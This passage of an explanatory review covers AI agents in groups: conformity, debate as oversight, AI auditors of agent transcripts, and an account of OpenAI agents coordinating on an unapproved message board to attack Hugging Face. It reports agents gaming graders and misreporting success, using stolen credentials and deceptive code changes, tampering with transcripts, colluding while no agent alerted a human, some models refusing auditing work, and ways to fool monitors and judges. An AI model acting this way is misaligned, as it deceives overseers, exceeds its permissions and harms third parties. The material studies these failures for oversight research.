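Discussion can even make the vote less accurate. Before the discussion, a majority of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have heard the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

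This argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, although exchanging reasons is the main point of a discussion. If agents could recognise good reasons, correct answers would gain support faster than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by preventing any agent from changing its answer once it was correct. Accuracy with Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%. The method is impractical because it requires knowing the correct answer, and it also preserves lucky guesses. But it shows how much discussion could improve accuracy if agents recognised correct answers.

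Discussion often makes groups of AI agents less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) gave three tests to ten groups of three agents, made up of different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In 21 of the 30 cases, the majority answer was less accurate after two rounds of discussion than before, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance. All ten groups became less accurate on common-sense questions.

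When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent gave the same answer. Telling agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not noticeably reduce these mistakes.

### How often models abandon correct answers

In a discussion, a model may be swayed by reasons, by social pressure, or by both. Conformity experiments isolate the social pressure by showing a model invented answers from other participants. The method goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found in 1951 that people gave in to a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

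In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave 12 open models simple picture tasks, such as choosing which of two coloured squares matched a third. They used only pictures on which a model was always right when it answered alone. They then told the model that up to ten other participants had given the wrong answer. Some models went from always being right to almost always being wrong. In a few large models, conformity levelled off after three or four participants had given the wrong answer, as it does in people.

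One model, Qwen2.5 32B, conformed much less when a fifth of the other participants were right, and hardly at all when half were. Models also conformed less when the answers were attributed to chatbots or children rather than to scientists or judges. Agents may therefore resist pressure from participants identified as AI systems better than these experiments suggest.

The rates are clearer for text questions. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open models to answer alone, then told them that other models disagreed. The table shows how often a model replaced a correct answer with the wrong one the others gave.

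| Other models' answers | MMLU | GPQA, hard science questions | SimpleQA, facts recalled without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that survived disagreement from one other model. Four wrong answers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. More accurate models conformed less, but larger models did not. The tests covered models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the rates may differ in the largest current systems. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models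 each question many times, compared their answers before and after an invented consensus, and confirmed that they also conform.

A model is sometimes right to give in to a group. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. One says yes and the other four say no. If their errors are independent, "no" has about a 93% chance of being correct, so the model that said yes should change its answer. If the other four are copies that always agree, they count as one opinion and the chance is only 50%. The four answers look the same in both cases, so a model that has learned from human writing to respect a consensus may give too much weight to a consensus among copies.

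### Debate before a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to evaluate directly. Two systems take opposite sides of a question and criticise each other's arguments, and a human judge rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an early experiment in which debaters revealed information that helped a judge with limited knowledge classify images more accurately.

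In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater writes a change to a program and the other looks for flaws in it. If the second debater claims that the program crashes when a list is empty, the judge only needs to test that case. For a longer argument, the first debater divides its claim into smaller ones, and the second picks one to dispute. If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds can reduce an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

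Early experiments gave mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts. In a 2023 experiment, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, and that more persuasive debaters improved accuracy more. This supports the premise, because persuasive skill would not have made the judges more accurate if it helped lies as much as truths.

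In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated subjective questions. They were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured, but in direct comparisons their arguments against those positions were rated higher in quality. The second speaker also had a significant advantage. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can show only that models are more persuasive when they argue sincerely, and sincere arguments can still be wrong.

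The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 human judges, and its title states the main result. Researchers often use a weak model in place of a person supervising a much stronger system, so their experiments may underestimate how much debate helps people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports more positive results for AI judges that assign rewards for training.

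A dishonest debater can win by hiding a mistake in an argument too complicated to check, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater divides an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know that the argument is wrong but be unable to find the false claim. If one of 1,000 equally plausible claims is false, a guess has only a 0.1% chance of identifying it.

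*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the rules so that the opponent does not have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides the argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and it loses if neither side can find a flaw. For example, if the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 99.9% probability, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the conclusion is doubtful even though no single claim looks false.

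The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the conclusion. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even without stability. The judge may therefore reject some true claims when stability fails, which is usually the safer mistake, but does not have to accept false ones.

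Other theoretical work limits how much computation an honest debater needs, so that a dishonest opponent cannot win simply by having more of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that such proofs depend on both the debaters and the judge following rules. If the judge breaks those rules, a lie can win even if the protocol is sound.

Predictable errors by the judge give a dishonest debater another way to win. If a judge is always impressed by technical language, for example, training that rewards winning will teach debaters to use more of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work suggesting that several different judges could reduce this risk. They would help only if they did not all share the weakness. Style can also mislead a judge. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model calmly gave the correct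 answer and another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. The judge, also a language model, often preferred the false one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training in which a weaker model judges a stronger one on mathematics problems. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well, in this case by fooling the judge. Debate reduced reward hacking and kept the judge's performance stable, but accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved. The researchers still expect debaters to learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also warn that sound reasoning may be much harder to recognise on questions of value than in mathematics.

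### Conditions under which disagreement helps

In these experiments, disagreement was most useful when the models differed, gave their first answers privately or could check the evidence.

Using different models has a small but consistent benefit in Turkmen and colleagues' panels, but the results are less consistent when models discuss their answers. When Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral in one group, discussion raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on school mathematics, but lowered it slightly on common-sense questions. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, 93.2% and 74.8% on the same three tests, so asking only that model would have worked better. Giving copies of one model different professions adds less variety than using different models. When Choi and colleagues did this, discussion beat voting by about 2 points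 on medical questions, but on school mathematics it scored about 80%, compared with about 94% for voting.

Private first answers preserve disagreement that a discussion could remove. Voting without discussion preserves all of it, which is one reason it performed well in Choi and colleagues' tests. In the picture tasks, most models also conformed less when told their answers would stay private than when they expected others to see them. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a position. After discussing it, agents underestimated this opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who read only the conversation would probably have underestimated it too.

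A developer can keep the private answers and still allow discussion. In one test, Choi and colleagues let an agent keep its answer whenever that answer matched the majority in the previous round. This raised the accuracy of a two-round discussion from about 73% to 76%, but a vote without discussion was still slightly more accurate.

Checkable evidence matters most because it can help a model reject bad advice without rejecting good advice. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a correct answer when the others were wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when the others were right. Instructions that improved one usually made the other worse, because telling a model to stand firm makes it resist correct critics as much as mistaken ones. On MMLU, the strongest published method raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of wrong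 answers they corrected by 15.3 points.

Asking models to work through the problem first was the only method that helped them both keep more correct answers and correct more wrong ones. In MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often derive the answer, the share of correct answers kept rose from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on recall, neither share changed clearly. The researchers divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, which makes the result less certain, although an independent rater agreed with their division on 56 of 57 subjects.

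Reasoning did not help in the same way on the harder science questions, probably because the models rarely derived the correct answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a software tool to help more, because its result does not depend on the model's own reasoning, but they have not tested this. A reliable record of a model's actions could provide the same kind of evidence when another model judges its conduct.

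## Experiments in which one model audits another

An agent's transcript records the commands it gave, the results that came back and often its written reasoning. An AI auditor is a model that reads the transcript afterwards and decides whether the agent misbehaved. This differs from reviewing code, because an agent can cheat and still produce a result that looks fine. Companies want help with auditing because agents write far more than people can read.

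### Testing auditors on transcripts with known answers

To measure an auditor's accuracy, researchers need transcripts for which people already know the right verdict. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI agents, built MALT for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

The collection covers two main kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. In one case of reward hacking, a model had to make a training program run faster, but it skipped the training and presented the untrained original as the result. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.

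METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking by searching for suspicious scores and words such as "exploit", with some help from models. People reviewed every case. The collection may overrepresent conspicuous cheating, because it excludes any cases the search missed.

A similar search for natural sandbagging found none, so METR produced it artificially. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. For example, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A check of 100 edited transcripts found no editing mistakes.

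For comparison, reviewers confirmed that 1,014 other runs were harmless. METR presumed that another 8,229 unreviewed runs were harmless too, but estimates that about 6% of them were not. Even a perfect auditor would seem to raise false alarms on that 6%, so METR tested auditors only on the reviewed runs.

The best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR also measured how often an auditor ranked a transcript with misconduct as more suspicious than a harmless one, with both picked at random. The best auditor did so 96% of the time for reward hacking and 91% of the time for sandbagging.

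Access to the agent's reasoning helped auditors much more with sandbagging than with reward hacking, where it made little difference. Cheating is usually visible in the agent's code, but deliberate underperformance may look like an honest failure. Auditors did about as well when METR had a model rewrite the reasoning to be vaguer, shorter or in a mixture of languages.

### Newer auditors and two refusals

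In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

Every auditor recognised one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. The model noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the library so that every solution would pass. The case was easy to judge because o3 explained its plan in its reasoning.

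Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Their suspicion is plausible, because Opus 5 judged thousands of transcripts for Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real programming sessions. A refusal is easier to notice than an auditor's mistake in clearing an agent. But a company that relies on one model could lose its auditor if an updated version refuses the task.

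The 80% figure for sandbagging probably overstates how well auditors can do against an agent that hides its intentions well. METR warns that its examples of instructed sandbagging are often obvious, and that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that relied only on the models' behaviour failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

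Sabotaged research is also hard to detect, because each choice in it can look reasonable. In Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, auditors receive a paper and its code, which has a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and estimate the probability that it was. One of the papers shows that a model told to like owls can pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers. The sabotaged code uses four different animals and 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and the effect disappears. Researchers often make such choices for innocent reasons, so an auditor has to know enough about the experiment to see why these matter.

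### Why most accusations can be false

If misconduct is rare, most of the runs an auditor flags will be harmless, even if it catches 80% of misconduct and flags only 5% of harmless runs. Suppose a company runs its agents a million times and 0.1% of the runs, or 1,000, involve misconduct. The auditor catches 800 of them but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless runs, so fewer than 2% of the runs it flags involve misconduct.

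At 15 minutes per flag, a person would need about 12,700 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work, to check them all. The auditor still reduces the number of runs to check from a million to about 51,000, and a flagged run is about 16 times as likely as an average run to involve misconduct.

The table shows how the same auditor would perform at other rates of misconduct.

| Runs with misconduct | Real cases flagged, per million runs | False alarms, per million runs | Flags that are real |
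|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 50% | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |

An auditor's flags can therefore look very reliable in a test like Redwood's, where half the cases are bad, even if each flag is nearly worthless in ordinary use. The rate of bad cases also depends on which model a company uses. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 test scenarios. At those rates, about 11% of the auditor's flags would be real for the first model and 96% for the second. Rates in ordinary work could be quite different, since researchers often design such scenarios to tempt a model into cheating.

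A company can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the auditor flags a run, but the auditor will then miss more misconduct. In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the flags to be correct, with the auditor still catching 80% of cases. METR's collection is too small to show that an auditor has reached that rate. Even if an auditor raised no false alarms on the 1,014 runs confirmed harmless, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

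### Counting misconduct without identifying every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can be accurate even when many individual flags are wrong, because a company that knows the auditor's error rates can correct the total:

estimated misconduct rate = (share of runs flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

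Suppose 10% of runs involve misconduct. The auditor flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, so it flags 12.5% of all runs. The formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%.

The correction is reliable only if the company knows the false-alarm rate precisely. A measured rate of 5% on 1,014 harmless runs could reflect a true rate from about 3.7% to 6.3%. The corrected estimate could therefore be off by nearly 2 percentage points in either direction, which is tolerable if the true figure is 10% but makes the estimate useless if it is 0.1%.

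For rare misconduct, people can check a random sample of the flags instead. In the first example, about 16 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags would be real cases, which suggests about 800 real cases among all the flags. Dividing by the 80% detection rate gives an estimated total of 1,000 cases, with a margin of error of about 500 either way because the sample is small.

Both methods still depend on the detection rate. If agents in ordinary use hide their misconduct better than those in METR's collection, and the auditor catches only 40% of it, the second method's estimate will be half the true rate.

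To estimate how often agents misbehave in real use, Transluce examined about 8,600 programming sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own work. The researchers looked for agents that oversold their success, for instance by saying that tests had passed without running them, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission.

Claude Fable helped turn each description into detailed instructions, which the researchers revised after checking results by hand. Opus 5 then judged the sessions and marked cases as severe if they were blatant or had serious consequences. In one example, a broken tool returned 16 empty replies to an agent's questions. The agent invented the user's answers and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow.

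| Severe misconduct | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The judge flagged at most about 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions for either kind of severe misconduct, so its false-alarm rate on those sessions cannot have been much higher than that. A strict definition can evidently reduce false alarms far below 5%. It may also cause the judge to miss severe cases, and these figures don't show how many it missed. The false-alarm rate could also be higher for SWE-chat, where the users and projects were different.

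### What happened when METR relied on AI analysts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an audit that was not part of a planned test. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Many of them contained millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

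The investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The agents wrote more than 1,000 pages and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that block cybersecurity work because they initially interfered with the analysis.

The analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When Sol searched for transcripts that agents had altered, it found 96 but missed several others. METR expects that more errors remain, because the investigators could check only part of the work and often struggled to understand the extracts out of context.

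METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change, though they had no authority to do so. The second analyst had the relevant facts, but its review made the audit worse.

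The investigators had no reliable protection against an analyst that lied. They noticed no lies, but they are not confident they would have detected one. Sol also had an unusual conflict of interest, because copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". METR worries that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating against the rules could have made the analysts more likely to do the same.

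Estimates of how common a behaviour was also depended on its definition. Sol classified at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. Correcting for false alarms cannot resolve this difference, because the investigators chose to count different things.

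METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But it also says nobody could have completed a similar investigation in the available time without AI. An audit without AI would have had to be much narrower.

### Whether a model from another developer audits better

METR's experience suggests that an auditor from a different developer might be less inclined to protect the audited agent and might make different mistakes. But the investigation can't show that another company's model would have done better. Sol may have adopted the agents' viewpoint because it resembled them, or because any model that reads millions of words from one side tends to accept that side's account. If the second explanation is right, a Claude or Gemini analyst would have had the same problem.

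Hall and Thompson have begun to study self-preference, an auditor's leniency towards models from its own developer, which they consider an open question. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, which is a reason to expect some leniency. But overlooking the use of a stolen password is different from marking a wrong answer as right, because a model may have learned to treat such use as serious whoever does it.

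METR's sandbagging examples all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they can't be used to test whether auditors are more lenient towards models from their own developer (self-preference). If an Anthropic auditor caught fewer of them than an OpenAI auditor, it might be lenient towards a related model or might just be worse at auditing. To tell which, researchers need examples of misconduct by models from both developers, and each auditor has to read all of them. The table gives invented results that would indicate self-preference.

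| Auditor | Misconduct caught in OpenAI agents | Misconduct caught in Anthropic agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 85% | 90% |
| Anthropic model | 80% | 75% |

The OpenAI auditor is better overall, but each auditor does 5 percentage points worse on agents from its own company. If the only difference were that Anthropic agents hid their misconduct better, both auditors would do worse on them. The comparison also has to hold the false-alarm rate constant, because an auditor can catch more misconduct by the other company's agents just by flagging them more often.

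Such a test would need roughly 800 cases of misconduct from each developer's agents to reliably detect a 5-point difference for one auditor. With METR's 103 natural cases of reward hacking, even if they were divided equally between two developers, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more.

If researchers found that an auditor was lenient, they could look for the cause by changing the name of the agent's developer in the transcript. An auditor that became more lenient when it saw its own developer's name would be responding to the group label, much as the models did in the experiments on group favouritism. If the name made no difference, the auditor might be recognising a familiar style of reasoning, or it might have the same blind spot as the agent. Researchers could also tell the auditor that the company would replace the agent if the auditor flagged it. If the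 auditor then flagged the same conduct less often, this would suggest it was shielding the agent.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a second auditor helps. In the earlier example of a million runs, 0.1% of which involve misconduct, suppose a person checks a run only if two auditors both flag it. Each auditor still catches 80% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of runs without misconduct.

| Correlation between the auditors' errors | Real cases sent to a person | False alarms sent to a person | Flags that are real |
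|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | about 2,500 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 720 | about 26,200 | 3% |

If the two auditors' errors are independent, the second auditor removes 95% of the false alarms but loses 160 of the 800 real cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it loses fewer real cases but leaves more than ten times as many false alarms. A company with few people to check flags would therefore gain much more from a second auditor whose false alarms differ from the first one's.

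Transluce used a similar arrangement with models from two developers. While the researchers were refining their instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each case the judge had marked as severe. It first had to make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decide whether the original verdict should stand. The researchers revised the instructions after examining the disagreements. This may have worked because the second model came from another company, or because it had to argue the opposite case. Giving a second Claude model the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

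A developer may also withhold an agent's reasoning from another company's model to protect trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, allowed METR to publish only 30 raw extracts of its agent's reasoning. METR's tests suggest that without the reasoning, reward hacking would be almost as easy to detect, but sandbagging would be much harder. A model from the same developer with full access could therefore be the better auditor for sandbagging, even if it were somewhat lenient.

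### How businesses use one AI to check another

Many business leaders already check one AI system with another, though usually to verify facts rather than to audit an agent's conduct. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 36% said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool. In the same survey, 29% said they verify AI output most of the time, and 31% said they do so only occasionally. 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. These figures do not show whether leaders who used a second tool made fewer such mistakes.

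Agents that act without approval leave more for an auditor to find, but the auditor can help only if someone collects the agents' transcripts. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey by the market research company Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. Among companies that had introduced AI quickly, 25% reported losing track of what their systems were doing or were allowed to do, or losing control of them.

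The GWI question about a "different AI tool" also doesn't specify how different the tools are. Products from separate companies often run on the same underlying model, so a manager who takes an answer from one product to another may be asking the same model twice.

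## What groups of agents have done outside planned experiments

Unlike the auditors in planned experiments, agents that meet in ordinary use often do not have the job of finding misconduct. There is also no control group, so their behaviour is better evidence of what can happen than of why it happens.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

On Wikipedia, volunteers run simple programs called bots that check spelling, undo vandalism and maintain links. These bots follow rules their owners wrote and have not learned from human text. If they come into conflict with one another, machines can conflict without inheriting the tendency from humans.

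*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined all edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and concluded that bots there do fight. It counted reverts, which undo another editor's change. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 for human editors. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years.

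Bots make far more edits than people, so comparing their total numbers of reverts is misleading. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts are a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between articles in different languages, possibly because the language editions had slightly different naming rules. Two such bots could each keep restoring the link that its own rules required.

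*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017), a reply to Tsvetkova and colleagues, argues that most reverts between bots were routine maintenance. Over 20 days in March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots. Wikipedia had moved its language links to a central database, and a committee of volunteers had approved Addbot to remove the old ones. Judged by reverts alone, this was the largest bot fight on record. It happened after the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted it as conflict.

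Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. Half of the reverts in articles undid a change at least 62 days old. This delay is weak evidence against conflict, because bots work through articles slowly and can take a month to respond even when they disagree. Better evidence is that after 93.2% of the reverts in English articles, the bot whose work was undone did not respond on the same page. Two bots can revert each other many times across the encyclopedia without going back and forth on any one page.

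Geiger and Halfaker did find some real conflicts, which show that programs can keep undoing each other's work without any human example to imitate, as the structural explanation predicts. But people wrote the bots' rules, so a conflict between two bots could be a disagreement between their owners that neither owner had noticed. The dispute also shows that a count of hostile-looking acts can consist mostly of ordinary work, so researchers have reason to be cautious when searching agents' records for signs of conflict.

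### The message board behind the attack on Hugging Face

Every approved Wikipedia bot has a known operator and a defined task, and an administrator can block it. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had organised themselves through a channel that nobody had approved.

According to METR, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

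The agents soon worked out the secret answers to their tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed a scorer would check their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

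The group never corrected this mistaken belief, although it had more than a thousand members who shared information freely. The agents had taken the belief from the same paper, and agents that rely on the same misleading source can all make the same mistake.

### One refusal, one veto and no report to a person

About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR looked closely at 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. These agents were already cooperating on a board they were not supposed to have, so they were not a random sample. The figure does not show how many of the tens of thousands of agents would have joined if they had all found the board.

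Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often said so. It found no case of an agent deciding the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent noted the problem and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious. A second agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join quickly, but they may have been busy with something else.

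Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board to approve or veto the plan. A second agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent did not object to the attack as a whole, and it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and none looked for a way. Others instead raised their concerns on the board, where they were addressing the same agents that were carrying out the attack. One of them called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log.

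Nearly all of the 700 attackers were copies of one model, so their failure to alert anyone is closer to one decision repeated many times than to 700 separate ones. If each had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, about seven would have done so, and the chance that none did would have been below 0.1%.

Many agents had already recognised the misconduct, so better detection would not have solved this problem. They resemble the reviewers in the Django study that described a fault but still approved the patch.

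### Help at a cost, and quarrels over shared work

The agents often helped one another when doing so didn't help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could make them fail, so others could learn from the result. One agent agreed to run a test that might crash it permanently. It never reported back, and the others warned the board not to repeat the test.

Some of this help came after pressure from other agents. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly end its chance of success, but tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent had already lost its chance of a valid score and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have gone ahead, though METR did not confirm this.

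These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left, and many volunteers believed the scorer would reject their work anyway because they had already seen the answer. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment set one up for itself but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too great. Still, METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

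The agents also quarrelled, mostly over shared resources. They had developed rules for claiming work, asking others to wait and vetoing plans, but did not always follow them. One agent found that somebody had overwritten files it had asked others to leave alone. It suspected a reckless or malicious peer and decided to restore its own version. Another agent announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

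On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign their messages with digital keys so that others could verify who sent them. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

In these cases, the agents got in each other's way while pursuing the same goal, more like the disputes between Wikipedia's bots than a fight between rivals. Their rules sometimes worked well. For example, when an agent responsible for a shared file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate. The agents could therefore build checks on one another when they needed them, but they used them mainly to protect the joint project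 and seldom to restrain it.

### Why so many agents joined

METR had AI analysts sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
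| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

These reasons fit the explanation that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. An agent that could not succeed honestly had a strong incentive to learn how the scorer worked, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But impossible tasks do not explain why the agents helped strangers with different tasks or why nobody reported the attack. An agent with an impossible task can also simply say that it can't be done.

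Training may explain some of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent with this training might treat a request on the board as a legitimate instruction, but METR could not investigate how the training had affected the agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinator.

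The similarity of the agents probably also mattered, because copies tend to make similar choices. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the sender and reader were the same model or similar ones.

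METR's figures hint that the choice of model affected whether an agent joined the attack. In METR's main collection of transcripts from agents that had used the board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. Sol therefore made up about 10% of the board's users, but only about 5% of the attackers. If both percentages are accurate, an agent running on Sol was about half as likely to join as one running on the research model. This estimate is rough because the 5% is rounded and Sol's agents may have stopped running before the attack began.

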